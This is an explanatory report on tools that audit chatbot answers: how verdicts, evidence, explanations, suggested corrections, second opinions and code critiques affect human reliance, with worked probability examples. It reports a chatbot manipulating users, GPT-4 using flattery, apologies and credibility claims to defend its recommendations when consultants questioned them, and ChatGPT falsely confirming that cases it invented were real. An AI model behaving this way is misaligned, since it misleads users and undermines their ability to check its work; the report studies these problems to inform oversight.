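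DISARM may have a similar drawback. After participants learned about the manipulation at the end of the experiment, general trust in AI assistants was lower than before in both groups. The belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had used DISARM. That distrust could protect them from another manipulative chatbot, but it could also make them reject good advice from a trustworthy one.

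The harm would depend heavily on how often the tool raised false alarms. If only 20 of 1,000 conversations involved manipulation, the hypothetical checker in the earlier table would flag 14 of them and 98 honest ones, so seven in eight of its warnings would be false. The language model that Smith and colleagues tried as a checker would probably do worse. Testing DISARM's interface on an honest chatbot, with some false flags, would show whether people can recover from such mistakes or start ignoring the warnings.

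## What happens when the tool gives its judgment, reasons or evidence

Users can recover from a false warning only if they have something to judge it by. A checker that marks the chatbot's 5% interest rate as unsupported could show the customer only that verdict, add a reason such as "the bank's document gives a different rate", or show the line from the document and let the customer decide. The verdict is quickest to read, but a customer who sees nothing else can't tell that the document dates from July 2024. A customer who is shown the line can notice the date, but may not bother to read the line.

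### Verdicts against evidence

Jain and colleagues compared these options using their Google DeepMind fact-checking assistant. They first had 475 paid online workers judge all 1,918 sentences without help. Individual judgments were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the assistant. But people did better than the assistant on the 280 low-confidence sentences, where its accuracy was 60.5%. The researchers then tested whether the assistant could still help people with these sentences.

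They divided the workers into ten separate groups, with an average of 72 people in each. One group had no assistance, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output:

- search results, with links and short extracts
- evidence, meaning word-for-word quotations that the assistant had selected from those results
- reasoning, which listed the claims in the sentence and explained how the evidence bore on each
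- verdicts on the claims and on the whole sentence
- the assistant's confidence in its overall verdict, such as "low (65%)"

One group saw a "debate" made up of two full sets of output, one giving the case that the sentence was accurate and the other giving the case that it was inaccurate. Everyone could also search the web themselves.

The table gives the share of correct judgments on the 280 sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

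| What people saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | No detectable change | No detectable change | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Debate | No detectable change | No detectable change | 64.9% |

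Evidence helped people when the assistant's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Showing the assistant's reasoning and verdict together helped most when the assistant was right, but did the most harm when it was wrong. For every 1,000 sentences as hard as these, people who saw both the reasoning and the verdict would make about 89 more correct judgments where the assistant was right and 65 fewer where it was wrong, a net gain of 24. The net gain would be about 58 for people who saw only search results and evidence.

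Evidence was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. It was significantly better than the debate or a verdict with a confidence figure, but not significantly better than the other forms, including reasoning with verdicts. The experiment therefore supports showing evidence more strongly than it supports hiding the verdict.

The results also don't show which part of the fuller display misled people. When the assistant was wrong, neither a verdict alone nor reasoning without a verdict significantly reduced accuracy, but a verdict shown with either the reasoning or the confidence figure did. The result for the verdict alone may have just missed significance, so it would be risky to conclude that showing a verdict alone is safe.

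Evidence may have done little harm partly because it was often sound even when the verdict was wrong. The assistant might find the right page and then misread it. Someone who saw only the quotation could then still reach the right conclusion. Jain and colleagues divided the sentences by whether the final verdict was right, so their results can't show what happens when the evidence itself is misleading.

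Selecting the evidence also seems to have mattered. People who saw only the search results did no better than those who worked alone, although they spent the longest on each sentence. All forms of assistance slowed people down, and evidence slowed them more than several other forms did. A tool that gives no verdict therefore takes more of the user's time, which paid workers may be more willing to give than someone who wants a quick answer.

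The debate neither helped nor misled people. It had twice as much text as the next longest display, so people may have ignored it. The researchers also had not trained the model to argue both sides. A shorter debate between models trained for the task might help more.

Warnings and a bonus did not prevent over-reliance. Everyone who saw the assistant's output read several notices that it could be wrong or misleading. In another test, the researchers offered workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Among people working without the assistant, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the assistant got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, but people who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than people who didn't. Among workers who could earn the bonus, seeing evidence no longer significantly improved overall accuracy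 (72.4% with evidence, 68.9% without).

### How accurate the checker has to be

These 280 sentences were the assistant's hardest cases, and its verdicts on them were wrong about 40% of the time. By a rough calculation from the table, reasoning and verdicts would work better than evidence alone once the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time, if people reacted to it in the same way on easier sentences. Consistent with this, Jain and colleagues found that some of the other displays did better than evidence on sentences where the assistant was more confident.

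However, a checker's overall accuracy may not be enough to make the choice. The imaginary checker from the earlier table gives the right verdict on 88% of answers, well above 74%, but only 44% of its flags are correct, compared with 96% of its passes. Users therefore need evidence most when judging its flags.

A developer could also have the tool decide the easy cases and leave the doubtful ones to people. Jain and colleagues accepted the assistant's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62%, and used a majority vote of unaided workers for the rest. Accuracy on the full set rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. With workers who saw the evidence instead, it reached 91.3%. However, they chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the improvement, so the improvement may be smaller on new sentences.

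Experience may also explain part of the further gain from evidence. The unaided votes came from the first round of the study, while the votes with evidence came from a later round open to earlier participants. When the researchers later tested both methods in the same round, accuracy was 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it.

### What happened as people gained experience

In that last round, the researchers opened the experiments to everyone in the pool, many of whom had already done similar work. Unaided accuracy on the 280 hard sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%, and evidence no longer made a detectable difference. People who saw everything, including the verdicts and confidence figures, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than people without help.

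A simple explanation is that more skilled people lose more accuracy by following a poor verdict. Unaided workers were 74.1% accurate on these sentences, almost 14 percentage points better than the assistant. The same display could therefore help a new employee but mislead an experienced one, which a developer would miss by testing a checker only on beginners.

But the researchers did not assign practice at random. More careful workers may have been more likely to return, and some had practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks. People could also take part in more than one experiment in the last round, so the groups were less separate than before. The benefit of assistance disappeared as the pool of workers changed, but the results don't show how much of this was due to learning.

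The harm was also limited to hard cases. Across all 1,918 sentences, people with assistance did better than people without it, but worse than the assistant alone. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two alone.

The accuracy figures are out of date because the sentences came from Gemini in late 2023 and early 2024, and the assistant was a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. A current checker would probably make fewer mistakes, and on different sentences. The more lasting finding is that a verdict with supporting reasons can lead people to the wrong judgment when they would have been right on their own.

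### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether an AI's explanations of its answers help people more than links to sources. The 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of supporting detail, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. A checker that explains its verdicts would give users the same kinds of material, although Theta answered the questions itself rather than checking another AI's answers.

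The first two columns of figures in the table show how often participants answered correctly. The last two are calculated from them and show what overall accuracy would be if Theta were right 50% or 90% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | If half its answers are right | If 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
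| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases. Adding an explanation to the sources helped when Theta was right but removed most of the sources' benefit when Theta was wrong. As with verdicts, the best choice depends on how often the AI is right. With the experiment's mix of answers, sources alone work slightly better, but with an AI that is right 90% of the time, sources with an explanation work better.

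The researchers chose unusually hard questions, which fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The correct answers were often surprising, so participants who saw no explanation or sources agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. People would probably reject more wrong answers on familiar topics.

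Explanations also made people less inclined to look further. Participants said they would ask a follow-up question for 65% of the wrong answers shown without an explanation or sources, compared with 28% when there was an explanation. Sources reduced the figure to 47%, but they also gave people another way to check. People spent an average of 1.39 minutes on wrong answers that came with sources, compared with 0.89 minutes on those without.

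However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. This difference may exaggerate the benefit of clicking, because more careful people may have clicked more often.

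The links were real and relevant, and usually led to accurate information. Broken or misleading links would probably help less, and could make a wrong answer look well supported.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, a 2023 study by Si and colleagues, reached similar conclusions with older models and about 16 people per group. According to Kim and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on the AI even when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues add that retrieved passages avoided this over-reliance. Explaining both sides of a question reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. Because the groups were so small, the study is best read as an early sign of a pattern that the two larger experiments later found.

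### Whether people notice bad reasons

Reasons could protect users by making a faulty verdict easier to spot. Kim and colleagues used ChatGPT to help write 12 explanations for wrong answers, three of which contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it didn't.

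This suggests that some people notice contradictions, but it is weak evidence about their effect. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. About 70% of participants still accepted the wrong answer when the figures that disproved it were on the screen. Kim and colleagues suggest that a tool could find and highlight such contradictions.

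In their study of planted faults in moral reasoning, Park and colleagues asked 800 people whether an explanation contained an error. They noticed 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the invented details, but only 39% of the omissions. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Ordinary users would probably notice fewer faults, since nobody asks them to look for any.

Confident wording, such as "definitely" and "it is evident that", lowered people's odds of reporting an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording. It had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the system or agreed with its judgment.

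People who agreed with the AI's moral judgment were also less likely to report a fault in its reasoning. They may have read less critically because they liked the conclusion, or agreed because they hadn't seen the fault. If the first explanation is right, showing the reasons before the verdict might help people read them more critically, but this experiment didn't test that order.

### Asking questions instead of judging

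A tool can also ask the user a question instead of giving a verdict. This avoids false alarms, but it doesn't tell the user where the fault is. For example, the tool might ask a customer what the chatbot assumed when it quoted the interest rate. The customer would have to realise that the answer assumes the rate hasn't changed since the document was written.

"Cognitive forcing functions" are designs that make people think before they can continue, such as requiring a first decision before showing the AI's advice. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report that earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues found that these designs reduced over-reliance, but that people often found the most effective ones frustrating or complex.

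Ghosh and colleagues tested questions about AI-written plans with 214 people. Each person reviewed five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. For each task, an AI had written a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps.

After reading the plan and draft, one group had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed. A second group named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Participants then wrote feedback on the AI's work, which the researchers used to judge whether participants had noticed the faults.

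People who answered the question about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the people who answered no question. Answering both questions also did not significantly reduce acceptance of faulty work.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions most effectively reduced over-reliance without adding to mental effort. That is too strong, because a question that reduces over-reliance must do better than no question, and doing better than the "what if" question doesn't establish this. The "what if" question may have distracted people from the faults, or chance may have slightly improved the results for one question and slightly worsened them for the other.

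Their second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with the raw results. In it, people who answered the assumptions question had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback, compared with people who answered no question. In the raw results, they gave accurate feedback more often. People also judged faulty plans less accurately than sound ones in the raw results, but more accurately in the adjusted results. The researchers may have accidentally swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback, which could explain both reversals. If so, the adjusted results would favour the assumptions question, but as published, the study can't show that the question helped.

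Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, although the group shown it accepted the most faulty work. Both questions appeared on every task, whether or not the plan had a fault. Combining them with a checker might work better, since the tool could then direct the question to the step the checker flagged instead of leaving the user to choose one.

### Asking the same model to check itself

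Many users have no separate checker, so they ask the chatbot whether it is sure. The chatbot then judges its own answer, and the user sees its reply as part of the conversation rather than as a separate verdict. One lawyer asked ChatGPT whether cases it had invented were real, and it replied that they were.

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study by Kate Kellogg of MIT and colleagues at Harvard and the University of Warwick, examined such challenges in a business task. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

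When consultants questioned a recommendation from GPT-4, its replies usually defended it. The first replies added statistics and other material that supported the original conclusion. If the consultants pressed further, the replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort. The apologies could look like corrections even though the recommendation hadn't changed. After more questions, the replies combined claims about GPT-4's credibility with further arguments and friendly language.

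Accounts of the study differ on its size. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants. Walsh describes 72 people who tried to validate GPT-4's output, so they may be a subset of the 244.

The study provides better evidence about GPT-4's replies than about their effect on people. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, told Walsh that users are persuaded or worn down until they accept the output, but Walsh doesn't report how many consultants did so. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* says only that the large volume of material "could" lead people to override their own judgment. To measure the harm, researchers would need to count how often a challenge ended with a consultant giving up a sound view for a worse one.

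The education commentator Stephen Downes doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 may have had good reason to defend its recommendation. He also points out that the study used OpenAI's 2023 model. Developers have since changed how their models respond to criticism, so the results can't show how often current chatbots behave this way.

Kim and colleagues, however, cite several studies in which language models often changed their answers when users challenged them or asked again. GPT-4 may have defended its answers more in the consultants' task because a recommendation is easier to argue for than a simple fact. A user who asks "Are you sure?" could therefore see the model defend a wrong answer or withdraw a right one.

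Whether a chatbot keeps or changes its answer when challenged is weak evidence of whether the first answer was right. Suppose a chatbot gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the user challenges them all. If it keeps 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, it changes 220 answers, 180 of which were originally right. About 8% of the answers it keeps are wrong, only slightly less than the 10% it started with. A change of answer is a good reason to check another source, but not to accept the new answer.

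In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions. Participants took inconsistent answers as a sign that the system was unreliable, and some asked it for sources. Links from the same chatbot can still be wrong, but the user can open and check them. The bank's customer would learn more by asking which document gives the 5% rate, and reading it, than by asking the chatbot whether it is sure.

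## Suggested corrections and replacement answers

If an auditing tool only flags a chatbot's 5% interest rate as unsupported, the customer still has to find the actual rate. A suggested correction of 4.5% saves them that work, but it also gives them a second answer that they can accept without checking.

Whether a tool suggests a correction or only flags an error matters most when people are in a hurry. A customer who sees only a flag and doesn't check the figure must either use a number they know is doubtful or go without one. If the tool also suggests a correction, the customer has a new figure that seems to have been checked. When the flag is a false alarm, the flag alone makes the customer doubt a right answer, but the correction also gives them a wrong one to use instead.

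A correction can also make checking easier. Someone who sees 5% and 4.5% side by side knows which figure is in dispute and can look it up in the bank's document.

### How the correction appears

An application can offer the correction beside the original, insert it and mark the change, or insert it without telling the user.

| Presentation | What the customer sees | If the customer does nothing |
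|---|---|---|
| Offered beside the original | "5%" with a flag, and "4.5%" as a suggestion | The original stays |
| Inserted with a visible change | "5%" crossed out and "4.5%" in its place | The correction stays |
| Inserted silently | "4.5%" | The correction stays |

Users can undo a correction that the tool has marked, but only if they notice it and decide to act. If the tool changes a correct answer without marking the change, users can't see the original and can recover it only by looking up the answer independently.

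Suggested corrections may need warnings of their own. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes InkSync, an editor that underlines each change an AI proposes to a document and lets the writer accept or dismiss it. In the paper's first study, people used AI tools to improve and personalise emails. Of 200 documents from that study, 28% contained minor factual errors and 12% major ones.

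The researchers then had InkSync warn writers about any edit that introduced new information, and suggest web searches to check it. With this verification step, people accepted 44% fewer inaccurate edits. A separate audit of the AI-written passages afterwards found up to 73% of inaccurate edits. InkSync edits a person's own writing instead of correcting another AI's answers, but a checker's replacement text can introduce false information in the same way.

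Without such an editor, users have to compare the two versions themselves. In the same team's survey of 64 office workers, 17% said they copied an AI's revised version of a document in full.

### The missing comparison

A researcher could measure what corrections add by showing one group flagged AI answers and another group the same flagged answers with corrections. Experiments like this on AI output are hard to find, and there may be none. Studies of flags alone can't show whether people accept or reject corrections. In the car-buying task, for example, people who saw a doubtful figure in red were not offered a replacement and had to ask the tool again.

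Developers sometimes take the benefit of suggested corrections for granted. *Integration of LLM Quality Assurance into an NLG System*, a 2025 paper on automatically written basketball reports, describes a language model that finds errors in the reports and suggests fixes, which users can apply or ignore. The developers assume that this helps users make effective decisions but don't test whether it does.

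An experiment would also need questions with more than two possible answers. If the only options are yes and no, a flag on "yes" already suggests "no", so a correction adds nothing. Much of the most closely related evidence comes from two-option tasks, so it shows how people react to a competing answer but not what providing that answer adds to a flag.

### Second opinions

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three experiments in which people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI gave its judgment on each review and was right on 15. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw the judgment of another person who had done the task without the AI.

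Second opinions made participants follow the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. In the group whose second opinions agreed with the AI most often (77% of the time), over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about six. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly in any group.

The balance would be worse with a more accurate AI. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 answers were wrong. If people reacted in the same way to those 1,000 answers, they would make 12 more correct decisions on the wrong answers and 55 fewer on the right ones. By this calculation, second opinions improve accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a third of the time.

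However, the second opinions in this experiment were not very accurate. The paper's agreement rates imply that they were right about 72% of the time in the high-agreement group, slightly less often than the AI. In the group where they disagreed with the AI most, they were right only about 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. A checker more accurate than the AI might help more.

Participants also seem to have read very little. The median participant finished the experiment in 176 seconds, although the 20 reviews totalled at least 5,600 words. People who skim that quickly have little besides the advice to base a decision on, so the results may not apply to someone who studies both answers.

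Even when the second opinion supported a wrong answer from the AI, participants were less likely to accept that answer than people who saw only the AI's judgment. The second opinion may have worked partly as a general reminder that the AI could be wrong.

In the second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that the second opinions came from another AI. The opinions were the same human judgments as before, and the label made no detectable difference to how much people relied on the first AI. This suggests that people treat a second model much like a second person, but a real model would disagree with the first AI on different questions than the human judges did. Two of the four groups that saw second opinions were significantly less accurate than people who saw none.

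The third experiment let participants request a second opinion. Just over a third of those with this option used it at least once. They asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086).

In an exploratory analysis, Lu and colleagues compared 31 people who had requested second opinions that usually agreed with the AI with people matched on traits such as age and education who didn't have the option. Those who asked followed the AI's wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 61% for the others, and did not reject its correct answers significantly more often. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, but this difference was not significant. The matching can't rule out that people who ask for a second opinion are more careful to begin with.

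Showing a suggested correction only when the user requests it is still a promising design, because people who have no reason to want a competing answer don't see one, but most people never request a correction.

### Several answers at once

Some applications, such as Microsoft's Model Council, show the user answers from several models. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how the number of AI advisers affects decisions. Each of the 260 participants made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. Each time, they made a first prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, then made a final prediction. The advisers were simple statistical models that were right 70% of the time, with explanations written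 by GPT-4o.

Three advisers led to better decisions than one on the income task (73.7% correct against 70.6%) and the dating task (medians of 68% and 64%), with no detectable difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

The level of agreement among advisers mattered more than their number. The table covers cases where a person had three advisers and their first prediction differed from the majority's.

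| Task | Switched to a right majority: all three agreed | Switched to a right majority: two against one | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: all three agreed | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: two against one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When all three advisers agreed, participants corrected more of their mistakes but also gave up more of their correct answers. A single dissenting adviser made participants more willing to keep their own view, which helped them when the majority was wrong but hurt them when it was right. With five advisers, a four-to-one split still improved participants' accuracy, but a three-to-two split did not significantly improve it on any task. Some participants said that disagreement confused them.

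Trusting a unanimous panel is often sensible. In the experiment, predictions on which all five advisers agreed were highly accurate. But different language models, especially larger and more accurate ones, often make the same mistakes, according to the analysis that Song cites. Three leading chatbots that give the same wrong answer could therefore mislead people more than a single chatbot would.

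A single model can also present two answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Seeing the model's two leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and people adopted wrong AI answers more often than not. This imbalance didn't appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers.

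A suggested alternative helps only if it is better than the original answer. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, a 2024 study, a simulated AI explained why its recommendation was better than another option. People followed its wrong recommendations about as often as when they saw an explanation of the recommendation alone. The researchers suspect this was because the other option was even worse whenever the AI was wrong.

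### Critiques of AI-written code

Research on programming provides evidence from longer and more open-ended tasks. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to critique code written by ChatGPT. For its training, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and recorded them. They then rated critiques of the altered code, partly on whether each critique found the inserted bug.

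CriticGPT attached each comment to a quoted piece of code. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opened files only inside a particular folder. Its code tested whether the file's path began with the folder's name. CriticGPT's comment described how a user could get round this check with a similarly named folder and suggested a safer function, but it didn't replace the code. A security study by Fischer and colleagues also showed programmers safer alternatives to insecure code, although that code did not come from an AI.

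CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also reported more trivial faults and more bugs that didn't exist. The researchers then gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a first draft of their own review. Contractors often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often rewrote them or added new ones.

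Contractors using CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews contained fewer invented or trivial faults than CriticGPT's own, but were no more complete. This suggests that the contractors were better at removing bad comments than at finding bugs the tool had missed. They were paid to review code carefully, so an ordinary user with a working program and a deadline might delete fewer false alarms.

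OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, second contractors who saw its critique found a serious problem 24% of the time. Second contractors without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the answers first rated "flawless". The comparison exaggerates the critiques' effect on reviewers, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. Some contractors may also have accepted a criticism that was wrong.

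### How often programmers accept an AI's fixes

AI code reviewers now propose replacement code that a programmer can insert with a click. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined such suggestions using data from 2022 to November 2025 from 300 open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They counted a suggestion as adopted if the programmer changed the same line to something closer to the suggested code and the change remained in the finished version.

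Programmers adopted 16.6% of 88,011 suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of 25,673 suggestions from people. Because the AI agents made more than three times as many suggestions, each source accounted for about 14,500 adopted suggestions.

The low rate for AI suggestions isn't necessarily a sign of under-reliance, since many of the suggestions were bad. The researchers looked at 383 that programmers had answered but not adopted:

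| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The suggestion was wrong or would have broken the code | 28.7% |
| The programmer fixed the problem in another way | 24.0% |
| The change was unnecessary or already made | 16.4% |
| The programmer said the problem was fixed, but no matching change appeared | 11.2% |
| The programmer preferred another approach or style | 10.2% |
| The programmer put the change off, or the reply was unclear | 9.5% |

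The programmers who fixed the problem in another way evidently found the flag useful but not the suggested replacement. A tool that only flagged the problem might have helped them just as much, yet these cases count as failures when success is measured by accepted corrections. The sample may not be typical, because about 85% of the reviews that AI agents started received no reply.

Adoption doesn't prove that a suggestion was right. Adopted AI suggestions lengthened the code by an average of 0.24 lines, compared with 0.09 for human ones. The AI suggestions also made the code slightly more complex, while the human ones made it slightly simpler. The researchers didn't measure whether the changes introduced bugs or security faults.

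Most of this evidence is about corrections to human work. Of 155,397 reviews by AI agents, only 928 were of code submitted by an AI agent, and in 94% of those the agent was reviewing its own code. About 31% of the 928 led directly to a related change, compared with 24.5% of AI reviews of code from human accounts. The researchers could identify AI authors only by account name, so some of the code from human accounts was probably AI-written too.

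According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Google reported that its developers used machine-generated edits to address 7.5% of reviewers' comments. This is a share of all comments, including any for which the tool offered no edit, so it isn't comparable with the adoption rates above. It also doesn't measure how many of the edits were correct.

### When accepting every correction helps

Acceptance rates alone can't show whether corrections repair more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. Suppose the imaginary checker from the earlier table flags 70 wrong answers and 90 right ones out of 1,000 and offers a replacement for each, and the user accepts them all. If 80% of the replacements for wrong answers are right and 20% of the replacements for right answers are wrong, the corrections repair 56 answers and spoil 18. The number of right answers rises by 38, from 900 to 938.

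In general, if the tool flags W wrong answers and R right ones, repairs a share r of the wrong ones and spoils a share s of the right ones, then:

net gain = (r × W) − (s × R)

The net effect is negative when the tool spoils more answers than it corrects. With the same flags, a tool that corrects 80% of the wrong answers it flags has a negative effect if it spoils more than 62% of the right answers it flags. A tool that spoils 20% of the right answers it flags has a negative effect if it corrects fewer than 26% of the wrong ones.

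A tool might also ignore the original answer and answer the question again. Of the 160 flagged answers, 90 (56%) were already right. If the new answers are equally likely to be right whether or not the originals were, more than 56% of them must be right to produce a gain.

The gain also depends heavily on how often the chatbot is wrong. The next table uses the same checker, which flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and the same rates of repair and spoiling.

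| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Repaired | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 50 | 280 | 10 | 270 |
| 100 | 70 | 90 | 56 | 18 | 38 |
| 50 | 35 | 95 | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| 20 | 14 | 98 | 11.2 | 19.6 | −8.4 |

The gain turns negative when fewer than about 3.4% of the answers are wrong. A correction tool that helped with an unreliable chatbot could therefore do harm after the developer switched to a more reliable one.

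The rates of 80% and 20% are assumptions, and real rates vary with the task. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation*, a 2024 pilot study, people marked mistranslated terms for a language model to correct. Nearly 70% of its edits to the marked words were right. A repair rate of 70% would reduce the net gain in the main example from 38 to 31. Without the marks, the model labelled its own translations correct and didn't follow the instruction to fix them.

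Suggested corrections may also introduce errors into correct answers. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) reports that language models tend to overcorrect grammar, and that asking one to avoid unnecessary changes didn't solve the problem. Such changes may be harmless when they affect only wording, but changing a correct interest rate creates a new error.

The formula counts every answer equally, but a bank might consider it worse to replace a correct rate with a false one than to leave a false rate in place. In the main example, the corrections would do more harm than good if each spoiled answer did more than about three times as much damage as each repair prevented.

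Users who see the original answer can also reject some of the replacements. Rejecting them at random doesn't help, because it reduces the repairs and the spoiled answers by the same proportion. A user who accepted half of each would gain 19 right answers instead of 38. A user who always recognised the right version would gain 56, so showing the original can add at most 18 right answers here.

To do better than someone who accepts every replacement, a user has to be quite good at telling good replacements from bad ones. If they reject half of the 18 that would spoil a right answer, they save nine answers, but they lose this gain if they also reject more than 16% of the 56 that would fix a wrong answer. Participants in the second-opinion experiments followed the AI less whether it was right or wrong, so there is little reason to expect people to be that discerning when they see two answers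 without evidence for either.

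## When a check creates unwarranted confidence

People who see a flag or a suggested correction at least know that an answer is in doubt. When the checker finds no fault with the interest rate the chatbot gave, the customer sees a green tick, a message such as "no problems found" or just the answer, and has little reason to look further. The answer may be correct, but the checker may also have missed an error, skipped the sentence that contains it or tested something other than what the customer needs to know.

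### What a clean result is worth

The imaginary checker from the earlier table leaves 840 of 1,000 answers unflagged, and 30 of those are wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result from rates instead of counts:

chance that an unflagged answer is wrong = b(1 − d) ÷ [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Here b is the share of answers that are wrong before the check (10%), d is the share of wrong answers that the checker flags (70%) and f is the share of right answers that it flags (10%). The share of unflagged answers that are wrong is 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.81), or about 3.6%.

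Before the check, the odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 9. A clean result multiplies those odds by (1 − d) ÷ (1 − f), or one third, giving 1 to 27. A flag multiplies the original odds by d ÷ f, or 7, giving 7 to 9. A flagged answer is therefore still slightly more likely to be right than wrong (90 of the 160 flagged answers are right).

A clean result from this checker always cuts the odds of an error to a third, but the risk that remains depends on how often the chatbot is wrong:

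| Answers wrong before the check | Unflagged answers that are wrong | Flagged answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 36% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 56% |
| 2% | 0.7% | 87.5% |

If half of a chatbot's answers are wrong, an answer that passes the check is more likely to be wrong than an unchecked answer from a chatbot with a 10% error rate. The bank's chatbot might get 2% of questions about opening hours wrong but half of the questions about interest rates in the week after a change. The customer would see the same green tick in both cases.

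A clean result is much weaker evidence that an explanation is sound when the checker misses most errors. In Park and colleagues' experiment, a model with general instructions caught 31% of the planted omissions and flagged 20% of the sound explanations. If 10% of explanations contained an omission, 8.7% of those that passed this check would still contain one.

Small risks also add up in a long answer. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims that all pass the check, and each has a 3.6% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, there is a 52% chance that at least one claim is wrong.

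A single accuracy figure can hide these differences. The imaginary checker gives the right verdict on 88% of the 1,000 answers. A tool that passed every answer unchecked would be right on 90%, but its clean results would be no evidence that an answer was correct.

### When users stop checking

Whether a tool reduces the number of errors that get through also depends on what users do with the answers it doesn't flag. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that users without a tool catch half of 100 wrong answers, so 50 get through. With the tool, they catch 80% of the errors it flags but stop checking the other answers. If the tool flags 70 errors, they catch 56 and let 44 through. If it flags only 50, they catch 40 and let 60 through, 10 more than without the tool.

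In general, a tool reduces the number of errors that get through if:

(d × h) + (1 − d) × v > u

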